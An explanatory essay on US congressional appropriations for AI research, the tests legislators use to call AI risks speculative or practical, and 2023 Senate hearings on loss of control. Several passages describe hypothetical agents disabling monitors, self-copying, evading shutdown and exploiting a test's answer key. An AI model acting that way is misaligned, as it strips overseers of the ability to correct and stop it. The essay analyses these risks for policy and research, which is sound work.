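# How the US Congress Sorts AI Risks into Speculative and Practical, and What Gets Funded

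## How Congress decides what to fund, and the AI risks it hears about

Since 2023, witnesses have told members of the United States Congress about many dangers from artificial intelligence (AI). Members tend to treat cyberattacks, weapons and spying by China as practical risks, and often treat AI systems that escape human control as a speculative one. These labels appear in hearings, in work on the annual defense bill and in arguments about the budgets of a few science agencies. They also matter for research funding, because alignment research seeks part of its money from the government and deals mostly with AI escaping human control, the danger legislators most readily call speculative.

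A senator can raise a worry at a hearing, but hearings do not fund anything, and the laws that grow out of them usually do not either. The Constitution lets money leave the Treasury only through "Appropriations made by Law", and Congress has built an elaborate yearly process around that requirement. Saturno and Lynch (2023) describe the process in *The Appropriations Process*, written for the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress.

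### From a hearing to an agency's account

Policy starts in the committees that oversee a subject. The armed services committees write the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law. The commerce committees handle technology companies and consumer protection. The House Science Committee oversees civilian research agencies, and the Commerce Committee does most of that work in the Senate. The homeland security committees oversee the Department of Homeland Security, which helps defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure.

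One of these committees holds a hearing, a member introduces a bill, and the committee marks it up, meaning members go through the draft and vote on changes. If both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it, the result is usually an authorization, a law that creates or permits a program and may recommend a funding level but provides no money. Sponsors of AI provisions often put them in the NDAA because it is one of the few bills that Congress treats as "must-pass" (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*).

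Congress authorizes programs separately from funding them. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023) traces this separation to complaints in the 1830s that disputes over new policy were delaying spending bills. The House wrote the separation into its rules in 1837, and the Senate did the same in 1850.

The House and Senate appropriations committees handle annual funding. Each has 12 subcommittees, and each subcommittee writes one spending bill for the fiscal year that starts on October 1. The president starts the process with a budget request, due in early February, and agencies follow with detailed justifications. The subcommittees question agency officials and take requests from other members, who can ask them to fund a program at a certain level or to include a sentence of instructions. Outsiders also write to appropriators. An April 2026 letter on the website of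 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, urged the leading House appropriators to prioritize the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

NIST develops measurement methods and technical standards, and it includes the federal government's AI testing office. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is a main source of federal money for university research outside medicine. The Commerce, Justice, Science bill funds both agencies, along with the FBI, federal prisons, weather forecasters and NASA (James, 2026, *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*). Each subcommittee normally works under its own spending ceiling, so AI testing at NIST competes for money with prisons and rockets. A separate bill funds the Defense Department, including its Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays outside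 teams to do risky, early-stage research. A DARPA program on AI therefore competes for money with ships and missiles.

The president's budget request is not binding. For fiscal year 2026, the administration proposed cutting the science agencies by 24 to 57 percent, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, but Congress still gave NSF $8.75 billion.

Each subcommittee chair offers a draft, the subcommittee and then the full committee amend it, and the two chambers negotiate a final text. That text mostly gives lump sums for large accounts. The appropriators set out how much they intend for particular activities in the explanatory statement that accompanies the act. Staff of the House Science Committee (2026) took their figures for enacted spending from that statement when they prepared a budget hearing in July. Finally, the agency turns the statement into a spending plan. For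 fiscal year 2026, Congress wanted those plans within 45 days of enactment.

### One program, ten million dollars

In a hypothetical case, a senator hears a witness describe AI agents (systems that take a series of actions on their own to complete a task) that keep working after their operators tell them to stop. The senator writes a bill creating a $10 million program at NIST to study how people can reliably shut such agents down. Both chambers pass the bill and the president signs it.

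The program now exists in law but has no money. Appropriators may give it $10 million, give it $3 million, or leave it out, and Saturno notes that they may do so for any reason. NIST cannot spend money that Congress provided for something else, so without new funding it could start the work only if one of its existing accounts were broad enough to cover it. Even without funding, NIST is still legally required to run the program, because Congress does not repeal a duty by failing to fund it.

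In the fiscal year 2026 NDAA, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI but, as Basumallik and colleagues note, allocated no dedicated staff or budget for it.

Suppose that the senator never writes the bill, and a colleague on the Appropriations Committee instead asks for one line in the explanatory statement directing NIST to spend $10 million on shutting down AI agents. NIST already has general legal authority to do measurement research, and a broad grant of authority can be enough for the House. NIST gets the money even though no law names the program. If NIST lacked that authority, a member could object on the floor, but the House can waive the objection, and the Senate's rule is narrower. Once the appropriations act is law, such an appropriation "carries its own authorization", according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending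 for Congress. Congress funds some Treasury programs that, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Budget Process* page, have never had an explicit authorization of appropriations.

So the number of bills about AI systems escaping control is a poor guide to spending, because Congress could pass a dozen of them without providing any money, and an appropriator could fund a laboratory with a single sentence.

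### "Up to" and "no less than"

The wording of that sentence determines how much NIST has to spend. If the appropriators write "up to $10 million", they set a ceiling, and NIST can comply by spending $2 million on the program, or nothing. If they write "no less than $10 million", they set a floor, and NIST has to spend at least that much.

Appropriators used both phrases for NIST in fiscal year 2026. They asked for "no less than" $55 million for its AI research and measurement work, and allowed "up to" $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing office called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Even people who follow these budgets closely can confuse the two phrases. When Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the bill, it described the $55 million as "up to", presenting the minimum as a maximum.

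How strongly Congress's spending instructions bind an agency depends on which document contains them. A cap in an appropriations act is law, and the Antideficiency Act forbids officials to spend past it (Congressional Research Service, *Congress's Power Over Appropriations*). An explanatory statement ordinarily records what Congress intends without legally binding agencies, but they tend to comply, partly because they will face the same appropriators the next year. Congress can also make the statement's figures binding by incorporating them into the act by reference. GAO (2010) examined such a case at the Secret Service, which also had to give notice before shifting more than $5 million or 10 percent, whichever was less, between activities.

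The 2026 act is somewhere in between. Section 4 of *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026) gives the accompanying statement the same effect on the allocation of funds as a statement from a formal House–Senate conference. This does not make every figure in the statement law. But Federal Budget IQ reports that Congress directed the agencies to follow the statement and barred them from cutting any listed program without the committees' approval.

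In an authorizing law, neither phrase provides any money. A sponsor may write that Congress shall provide "not less than" $10 million, but the House has held that such language is only an authorization.

### What happens when Congress is late

All this assumes that Congress finishes its spending bills, which it rarely does on time. If they aren't finished by October 1, it passes a continuing resolution (CR), a stopgap law that keeps agencies running, usually at the previous year's rate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions* (2025), Congress has needed at least one in all but three of the 49 fiscal years since 1977. From fiscal year 1998 to 2025, the stopgaps lasted an average of 118 days.

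A stopgap is a nuisance for a program that already has $10 million a year, but much worse for a new one. The current stopgap covers the 72 days from October 1 to December 11, 2026, so the existing program would get about 72/365 of its money, or just under $2 million. A typical CR forbids agencies to begin any activity that had no funding the year before, which budget officials call the ban on "new starts". Section 104 of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026), the committee's draft of the current stopgap, contains that ban, and section 110 allows "only the most limited funding action". If Congress meant to fund the invented program for the first time this year, the program would have to wait, though NIST might begin with money left over from earlier years, which the rules permit in some circumstances.

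Requested increases stall in the same way. In March 2024 NIST asked for $47.7 million more for AI research, standards and testing. A year later Congress passed a continuing resolution for all of fiscal year 2025. It kept the previous year's funding structure in place through September, according to a letter to appropriators from Public Knowledge (2025), a technology policy group.

Congress can write exceptions to the ban, known as anomalies. One in the August draft let the Defense Department spend up to $2.853 billion on national security systems, the computer systems that carry its most sensitive work. An exception needs a sponsor with enough influence to get it into a bill that party leaders and senior appropriators negotiate in a hurry, and small, unfamiliar research programs seldom have such a sponsor.

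The signed version passed the Senate 90–6 and the House 370–48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, and it kept the ban. Neither chamber had completed the 12 regular bills by November 30, Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*. Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Appropriations Committee, expected another stopgap "until sometime in February or March".

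### Four kinds of risk

Witnesses bring Congress a long list of AI dangers, and most of them fall under four headings.

Misuse is a person's use of an AI system to do harm, as when a criminal has a chatbot write code to break into a hospital's network.

In theft and espionage, the AI system is what somebody wants to take. A foreign intelligence service might break into a company and copy the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable models at a given time. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever holds them can run the model. In the fiscal year 2026 NDAA, Congress told the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by hostile states.

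Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. For example, a company might use an AI agent to maintain its servers. With no attacker involved and no instruction to do so, the agent could switch off a monitoring program that slows it down, copy itself to a machine the engineers have forgotten about, and keep running there after they shut down the original.

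Everyday harms are those AI causes in ordinary commerce and administration, such as bias and fraud. A hiring program is biased, for example, if it marks down applicants from one neighborhood. Fraud is a harder fit because a swindler who clones a grandchild's voice to ask for money is, strictly speaking, misusing a tool. Fraud still belongs with the everyday harms because legislators usually deal with it through consumer protection law rather than national security policy.

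The hardest boundary to draw is between misuse and loss of control, because it depends on who intended the harm. The hospital break-in is misuse if a criminal ordered it, but loss of control if an agent did it unasked while pursuing another task and its operators could not stop it. The hospital's security staff would see much the same network traffic in both cases.

### Alignment research and cybersecurity research

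Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. Some study training, such as how to reward a model for admitting a mistake instead of hiding it. Others run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, a researcher might leave a test's answer key within a model's reach and see whether the model uses it. Still others examine a model's internal activity, hoping to detect plans the model does not state.

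Cybersecurity research studies how to keep intruders out of a system, or how to limit the damage once they are in. The AI security policy that Congress required of the Defense Department in the 2026 NDAA has a similar focus. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the risks it lists include counterfeit parts, data poisoning (slipping corrupted examples into what a model learns from), jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its restrictions) and unauthorized access. Each of these normally involves a person tampering with the system. A department could guard against all of them and still run a model that pursues something its users never intended, even with no one interfering.

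Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has used the term "alignment" himself. In a January 2026 memo that Basumallik and colleagues quote, he wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment".

Cybersecurity and research on loss of control of AI share tools. A sandbox, a sealed computing environment, can contain a hacker's program or an AI agent that researchers do not yet trust. Software that monitors a network for intruders can also monitor an agent. An agency could therefore count a grant for better sandboxes as either kind of research in its spending plan, and a legislator who thinks loss of control is far-fetched might vote for it as cybersecurity.

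## What "speculative" and "practical" mean when legislators use them

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who once did graduate research on AI, chaired the House task force on the subject in 2024. In WTOP's *Road to Responsible AI* (2024), he said that the average American, asked about AI's chief dangers, would give "an answer out of a 'Terminator' movie". In a profile in the Press Herald, a Maine newspaper, he ranked several other dangers above what the reporter called the "hypothetical notion of AI ending humanity".

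A film plot can be a bad guide to policy because nothing like it has ever happened, because it is very unlikely, or because it is too far off for today's Congress to do anything useful about it. One of these objections can apply to a danger when another doesn't, and legislators rarely say which one they mean. They use at least six tests to separate speculative risks from practical ones.

### Six tests

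By the test of precedent, a danger is practical if harm of that kind has already happened outside a film or a laboratory. Obernolte's "Terminator" remark relies on this test, since there has been no robot army. The word "demonstrable", which the Commerce Department put into CAISI's mission, might also refer to precedent, though a harm can be demonstrable because a researcher can reproduce it in a test.

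To legislators, a danger is practical if some person or government would intend the harm. In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed federal oversight of frontier models. King said in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, a press release from Reed's office, that the aim was AI that "cannot be misused by bad actors looking to cause harm". Congress knows how to deal with bad actors, whether by deterring them, sanctioning them or sending them to prison. A company whose AI agent runs out of control may have been careless, but it did not intend the harm.

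By the standard of measurement, a danger is practical if someone can check its size, either by counting incidents or by running a test that could come out either way. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, four senators led by Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, acknowledged the limits of this standard in its May 2024 policy roadmap. The senators wrote that committees should look for proxy metrics (indirect measures such as the amount of computation used to train a model) where "testing and evaluation are insufficient to directly measure capabilities".

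In one sense, a danger is practical if an existing agency is already responsible for preventing it. Romney's group thought Congress might need a new agency because frontier models "pose novel risks that do not fit neatly within existing agency jurisdictions". This directly affects funding, because a danger that no agency is responsible for may need an authorizing law before appropriators can fund work on it.

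When the distinction is about timing, a danger is practical if the harm could arrive within the period the speaker is planning for. For an appropriator, that period is often a single fiscal year, but the working group asked committees to consider "short-, medium-, and long-term risks".

Defined by probability, a danger is practical if its chance of happening over a given period is above some threshold. In practice, speakers state neither the period nor the threshold. The working group asked committees to assess "the likelihood of AGI development and the magnitude of the risks". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. The senators were right to ask about magnitude as well, because probability alone does not measure how much a danger matters. If a disaster has a chance *p* of happening each year and would kill *L* people, the expected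 loss is *p* × *L* deaths a year. A one-in-a-thousand annual chance of losing a million people therefore has the same expected loss as an accident that reliably kills a thousand people every year.

Probability is easy to confuse with timing. A harm can be distant and nearly certain, or it can be possible tomorrow and very unlikely.

### Five cases

The answers below are as of December 2026. Some of them are rough judgments, particularly in the last two rows.

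| Test | AI-assisted hack | AI help with a bioweapon | Theft of model weights | Agent breaks out of a test | Takeover by a superhuman system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | Yes, many | No publicly known attack | Weights have leaked | Yes | No |
| Culprit | Criminal or state | Terrorist or state | Thief or foreign spy service | None, though a developer may be careless | None, unless someone builds it for that purpose |
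| Measurement | Incident counts and tests | Tests of how much a model helps, but not of an attack | Security tests | Repeatable tests | Tests of some components only |
| Ownership | FBI, Homeland Security | Defense, Energy, Homeland Security | FBI, National Security Agency | Unclear | Nobody |
| Timing | Now | Disputed | Now | Now | Disputed |
| Probability | Near certain | Low in any one year, but disputed | Substantial | High for some models in some tests | Disputed by orders of magnitude |

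The sorting looks obvious in the two outer columns because an AI-assisted hack passes every test and a takeover does not clearly pass any. A speaker who has these two cases in mind has no reason to ask which test determines how a risk is sorted.

Congress treats AI help with a bioweapon as a practical danger although it has no known precedent. AI agents already break out of tests, and researchers can study this in repeatable experiments, yet these breakouts fit awkwardly in the practical category because nobody intends them and no agency is clearly responsible for them. If "practical" simply meant "has happened", breakouts would count as practical and AI help with a bioweapon would not. This comparison carries less weight for 2024, when breakouts were mostly something researchers warned about, but a legislator who relied on precedent then should have reclassified them since.

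Sometimes a legislator can make a remote fear practical by focusing on a part of it that an agency is responsible for. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, signed the May 2023 statement in which scientists and technology executives called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI". In legislation, he and Representative Sara Jacobs asked for a human in the loop on any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024). The House Armed Services Committee, which oversees the agency responsible for launch decisions, included the provision in its defense bill.

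### How three documents of 2024 drew the line

Senator Jack Reed's office (2024) published the Romney group's framework with a cover letter dated April 16, 2024. The senators named "four extreme risks", the development of biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. Their framework would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations that were either general-purpose or built for work in one of those four fields. Anyone selling or renting out that much computing power would report large purchases and verify customers' identities. Developers would notify an oversight body before training, build in safeguards against the four risks, protect the model from theft and get a license before release.

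The licensing evaluation "would only consider" safeguards against those four risks, so it leaves out loss of control. A developer whose model gave no useful help with weapons would still qualify for a license even if an examiner found that the model disabled its own monitoring software whenever it could. The only provision for other risks was a requirement that the oversight body study new ones and report them to Congress.

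The senators included weapons of mass destruction without citing any attack in which someone had used AI to build one, so a lack of precedent does not explain why they left out loss of control. They cited warnings from officials, work by the RAND Corporation and by university researchers on whether language models could help with biological attacks, and an exercise in which a chatbot gave instructions for a dirty bomb. They conceded that a determined person could already find much of the information online. In the worst case, they wrote, terrorists or hostile states could use the models "one day". Alignment researchers offer much the same kind of evidence, namely tests on current models and expert judgment about future ones. The main difference is that they are concerned with harm caused by the AI itself, while the senators were concerned with harm caused by people using it.

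The four senators presented the framework as an addition to proposals on other dangers, and Romney spoke of "enormous risks to national security and our humanity at large". They also invited comments, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about uncontrollable AI, replied. Its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) asked them to cover autonomous systems that people struggle to control, because these could cause a catastrophe even when their users mean well.

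The senators did not take up that request. In December 2024, they and Maggie Hassan introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Hassan's office, lists the threats the bill covers as chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber. Radiological weapons were new to the list, and loss of control was still missing. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) still welcomed the bill as one on "existential risks", a phrase many people use for human extinction caused by AI itself. ARI's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks* quotes the group's president, Brad Carson, using the phrase. Its headline could easily lead readers to think the bill covered loss of control.

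The Senate working group's roadmap of May 2024 is a list of requests to committees, with no bill attached. The senators had held three briefings and nine forums with more than 150 experts. One forum, held in December 2023, was titled "Risk, Alignment and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", according to a footnote in the Romney group's letter, but the roadmap lists it as "Safeguarding Against AI Risks". Roll Call found only one mention of existential risk in the roadmap and its associated material, a remark that some participants in a briefing were "quite concerned" about severe harm. However, the roadmap's introduction also lists "potential doomsday scenarios" among the reasons the group came together.

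The working group deferred the question of whether anyone could control AGI. Citing uncertainty and the lack of an agreed definition, it asked committees to define AGI more precisely and estimate its likelihood and risks before writing policy. But the senators acknowledged that the intelligence agencies were already monitoring adversaries' work on AI, "including artificial general intelligence (AGI)", and, without waiting for a definition, encouraged legislation to strengthen that monitoring.

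The group wanted at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI innovation. Its research priorities included "transparency, explainability, privacy, interoperability, and security", along with money for NIST's AI testing and the AI Safety Institute. For defense, it listed work on AI-enhanced chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Alignment is not on either list by name, though some alignment research could have qualified, since explainability covers part of what researchers do when they examine a model's internal activity.

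The House AI Task Force, led by Obernolte and Lieu, published its report in December 2024. A month earlier, WTOP reported that the task force had held more than 15 hearings, and Obernolte said he was "cautiously optimistic" that the report would be Congress's most forward-looking document on AI. The task force organized the report by subject, with chapters on national security, research and standards, healthcare, agriculture and financial services, among others. It favored making policy sector by sector and in small steps, and it found little evidence so far for restricting open models, whose weights anyone can download.

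The report has no chapter on loss of control, so I would count that risk as excluded, except where the report's general support for research and standards might cover it. A major reason is that the report is organized by sector. This in effect applies the ownership test before any other, which leaves no place for a danger that belongs to no sector.

Obernolte's position has since changed. According to his office, he and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, later wrote the FRONTIER Act. Its full name includes "Frontier Risk Oversight" and "Independent Evaluation", which suggests an attempt to meet the measurement test.

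### Loose warheads and asteroids

Congress has funded some well-regarded programs to prevent events that had never happened. In 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up with tens of thousands of nuclear warheads on its territory. No terrorist had ever set one off, but Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar wanted to pay for securing and dismantling the weapons. The Nunn-Lugar program began as a proposed amendment to the NDAA, as Basumallik and colleagues note. Its first version passed late in 1991 as part of other legislation and let the Pentagon use up to $400 million of existing defense money. Congress later expanded the program through the annual NDAA.

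There would have been no precedent until someone stole a warhead. The program did well on other tests, though, because it was easy to imagine a culprit, the warheads could be counted, and the Defense Department was an obvious agency to take responsibility.

Asteroids are a better comparison for loss of control because nobody intends them. No impact in recorded history is known to have destroyed a city, although a meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 injured more than a thousand people, mostly with broken glass. The chance of a major impact in any given year is tiny, yet in 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 meters across. In 2022 NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it.

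So Congress can act on a risk even if it has no precedent or no culprit. But people can count warheads and asteroids. Astronomers can find an asteroid, calculate its path and say decades ahead whether it will hit. Nobody can do that for a superhuman AI system, and what researchers study changes with every new model. I think the skeptics' case is strongest on measurement.

The asteroid program also suggests an answer to them, because Congress paid for the survey before anyone knew how many dangerous objects there were.

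### Is the sorting reasonable?

The case for sorting risks into speculative and practical starts with scarce money. Money spent studying runaway AI does not go to the FBI agents who investigate hospital hacks, which hurt people this year. That is a good reason to ask what each dollar buys, but the label "speculative" doesn't measure that. A small grant in a thinly funded field might buy more than the same amount added to a large cybersecurity budget, or it might buy very little if nobody yet knows how to do the research well.

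Another argument is that claims about takeover can't be proved wrong, because misbehavior confirms the fear and good behavior may mean the model is hiding its intentions. I find this fairly persuasive against the broadest version of the claim, but much weaker against narrow ones. For example, an experiment can refute the claim that a particular model will not switch off its monitor when it has the chance. A skeptic can reply that a clever model might recognize the experiment and behave, so passing it wouldn't settle the question. An alignment researcher would say that this is why someone should fund better experiments. Their underlying disagreement is about whether studying the measurable parts tells us much about the whole, and I don't see how to settle that in advance.

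Another suspicion is that distant fears are good for AI companies because they advertise how powerful the products are, draw attention away from bias and fraud, and could help justify licenses that startups cannot afford. Executives from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic signed the 2023 extinction statement. But companies can also have a commercial interest in playing down such fears. IBM, which promotes open-source AI, urged Congress not to license advanced models, and its chief privacy officer told a Senate briefing that she did not think AI was an existential risk. Roll Call reported that IBM and its subsidiaries had spent $5.6 million on lobbying the year before, on AI among other issues. IBM preferred to let the courts hold developers and users liable for the harms they cause. That approach builds the precedent test into law, since courts award damages only after someone has been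 hurt.

An opinion writer for Fox News objected to basing policy on fiction, citing an Associated Press report that the president had come away more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI. The writer argued that rules built on such stories can be "detached from actual conditions" and get in the way of useful AI. This is a fair concern about rules, but it applies less to research, which doesn't restrict anyone's product and helps find out what the actual conditions are.

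One argument against this sorting is that it delays regulation. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official at the Center for a New American Security, argued in a report quoted by Roll Call that waiting for "concrete harms" before regulating frontier AI would almost certainly mean regulating too late. Congress moves more slowly than AI, new abilities are hard to predict, and models spread quickly once they exist. Romney, who wanted action, described Congress as "slow as molasses". But early rules may rest on bad guesses. The 10²⁶ threshold, for example, is a guess about which models will be dangerous, and the senators planned to revise it regularly.

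One proposal tries to avoid the timing dispute. Under an if-then commitment, a company or government agrees now on what it will do if a model shows a certain ability. For example, if a model in a test can copy itself to an outside computer, its developer must delay release until it can reliably prevent that. People who disagree about when, or whether, this will happen can sign the same commitment, because it requires almost nothing of the doubters if they are right. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) states that adoption "does not require agreement on whether major AI risks are imminent". It does require someone to build the test, which for loss of control is alignment research.

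MIRI's point about well-meaning users is an objection to the culprit test. Knowing whether anyone intended a harm helps us decide whom to punish, but not predict how bad the harm will be. Congress accepts this in aviation, where it pays federal investigators to study crashes that nobody intended.

I think the ownership test is the weakest of the six as a guide to funding. A danger fails it when Congress has not yet made anyone responsible for addressing it, so using the test to decide what to fund mostly preserves earlier decisions. The measurement test has a milder version of the same problem, since much of the disputed money would pay for learning how to measure the dangers.

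Someone can think an AI takeover is unlikely and still want AI safety research. At a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable in April 2026, Representative Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us". According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), posted by the office of Rep. Dave Min, Atkinson added that the federal government should "seriously fund AI safety research", because "We need to know a lot more about how the models work."

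## Loss of control as a subject of its own in hearings

Congress had heard Atkinson's request before. On May 16, 2023, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked three witnesses what they would do about AI if they were "queen or king for a day". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, called for, among other things, funding for AI safety research on both short-term and long-term dangers. He was complaining that it was more popular to fund bigger models when Kennedy cut him off to hear from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI.

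The witnesses testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. The committee's full transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), records what happened each time somebody brought up loss of control.

Kennedy had come close to the subject when he asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone, intentionally or not. Altman proposed a licensing agency, independent audits and tests for dangerous abilities, including whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself onto computers outside its developer's control. Kennedy asked him to send the details, then asked whether Altman could administer such rules himself and whether he made a lot of money.

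Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, later asked which abilities should bring a model under a licensing law. Altman suggested the ability to persuade people and the ability to help create new biological agents. He didn't mention self-replication this time, and Ossoff went on to ask about police use of AI predictions.

### From extinction to jobs

Earlier that morning, Blumenthal had raised extinction with Altman while moving from "nutrition labels" for AI to employment. He read out a line Altman had once written, which called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and suggested, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs". Blumenthal said job losses were his own biggest nightmare, then asked what Altman's was and whether he shared the concern.

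Altman answered the question about jobs rather than the open one about his nightmare. He expected a significant effect on jobs that would be hard to predict, with better jobs afterward. He also advised the senators to think of GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, as "a tool, not a creature", that people largely control. His claim about control covered only GPT-4, while the line Blumenthal had read out was about superhuman systems.

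Blumenthal asked the other two witnesses for their reactions. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, began with "On the jobs point" and described her company's training programs. Marcus predicted that AGI would eventually replace a large fraction of human jobs, perhaps in 50 years. He then said he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is".

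Blumenthal let Altman respond. Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways, but he didn't describe any of them. Blumenthal thanked him and said he hoped other companies would follow OpenAI's example. Hawley then asked whether language models that predict public opinion could help someone manipulate voters.

Altman had written the line in a 2015 blog post, where he worried that a machine might wipe people out while pursuing some unrelated goal. Reading it as a warning about unemployment was a mistake, and Marcus gave the subcommittee a chance to correct it. Someone only had to ask Altman which ways of causing harm he had in mind.

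Nobody did, for ordinary reasons. Each senator had seven minutes, and there was more to say about jobs because companies were already announcing cuts. Later in the hearing, Hawley listed AI's potential harms, starting with job losses. "And this isn't speculative," he said, citing a report that IBM might lay off 7,800 people. The rest of his list was invasion of privacy, manipulation of behavior and opinions, and damage to elections. He asked whether he had missed anything, but moved on to a proposed pause in AI development before anyone could answer.

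The witnesses mostly accepted these priorities. Marcus observed near the end that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk", but added that he didn't think AI had reached that stage. Altman thought it was right to spend most of the time on current risks, but he wanted Congress to make time for later ones too. Blumenthal replied that the greater danger might be closer than many people realized. Hawley's press release, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), led with election integrity and company liability.

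### Two meanings of control

Ten weeks later, the same subcommittee heard Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testify about loss of control, among other subjects. Amodei runs Anthropic, an AI company that presents safety as its purpose. Bengio, of the University of Montreal, helped develop the methods behind current AI. Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, has spent much of his career on how to keep AI systems under human control.

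Blumenthal raised the subject himself this time. In the July transcript, which the Senate Judiciary Committee also titled *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he said people he met were most gripped by "the science fiction image of an intelligence device out of control". He thought the witnesses' written testimony supported those fears. He wanted a new agency to fund research on countermeasures, for example against an AI system that resists being turned off.

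Bengio listed "loss of control of superhuman AIs" among future risks. He and other researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could arrive within a few years or decades. Since nobody could show that current methods were safe, he asked for at least as much spending on protecting society as the world spends on making AI more capable.

In his written testimony (*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023), Russell described his research as a search for ways to keep power over entities that will eventually be more powerful than people. He said control can fail when developers give a system a fixed goal but specify it badly, as King Midas did when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. The system then pursues that goal rather than what its developers meant. His example was social media algorithms,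 which learned to manipulate users because companies trained them to maximize clicks. With large language models, he said, developers don't even know what the goals are. He wanted a mandatory kill switch for any system that breaks into other computers or copies itself.

Amodei described bias and misinformation as short-term risks, misuse as a medium-term risk, and the possibility that truly autonomous models might threaten humanity as a long-term risk. He spent his opening statement on the medium-term risks, particularly biological weapons, because of their "alarming combination of imminence and severity".

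In 1951 the computer scientist Alan Turing warned that people should expect machines to take control. Russell joked that humanity's response was like sending an out-of-office reply to approaching aliens. Blumenthal opened the questioning by agreeing that "we have to be back in the office to answer that email". He then said that the 2024 election was part of the time horizon, since there was "nothing better than an election to focus the attention of Congress". He asked each witness about immediate threats to the election, and they talked about deepfakes, watermarks and personalized disinformation.

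Hawley then asked "who controls this technology currently". He was thinking of Google, which had reportedly invested $300 million in Anthropic, and Microsoft, which reportedly had a stake of nearly half in OpenAI. In his opening statement he had said that the "true nightmare" was AI in the hands of a few corporations and governments. Russell's question was different: whether any human could control a very capable system. The two questions are related, since a company racing for profit has less reason to hold back a system it can't reliably stop, but breaking up Google would not provide a way to stop such a system.

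The other senators asked about matters they already worked on. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, chaired the Rules Committee, which handles election law, and asked about fake candidates and scams that imitate a relative's voice. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked about privacy and Nashville's songwriters. No senator on the panel had a comparable responsibility for loss of control over AI, so it came up only if someone chose to raise it.

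Blumenthal raised the subject again in the second round. He described an AI system that could develop a pandemic virus "on its own" or decide to contaminate Washington's water supply. He asked whether people could develop countermeasures and whether the new agency should do so.

Amodei said regulation would be "a rubber stamp" if nobody could measure the risk, and recommended funding NIST and a national research cloud (shared computing power for academics). He expected truly autonomous models to arrive somewhat later than the biological risks, which he put two or three years away. Bengio guessed that good regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps 100 times less likely, though he didn't explain the number. Since some risk would remain, he wanted nonprofit laboratories in several allied countries to work on defenses.

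Russell recalled that nuclear plant designers once had to show that a reactor would have a major core accident no more than once in 10,000 years, and said the standard was now one in 10 million. Engineers could meet it because they understood their materials and designs, an understanding that AI developers lack. He also doubted that public money could keep up with private investment. He had seen estimates that about $10 billion a month was going into AGI startups, a rate roughly ten times the NSF's entire budget. He proposed making companies withdraw any system that broke certain rules until they could show it would never do so again, which would push them to pay for the safety research themselves.

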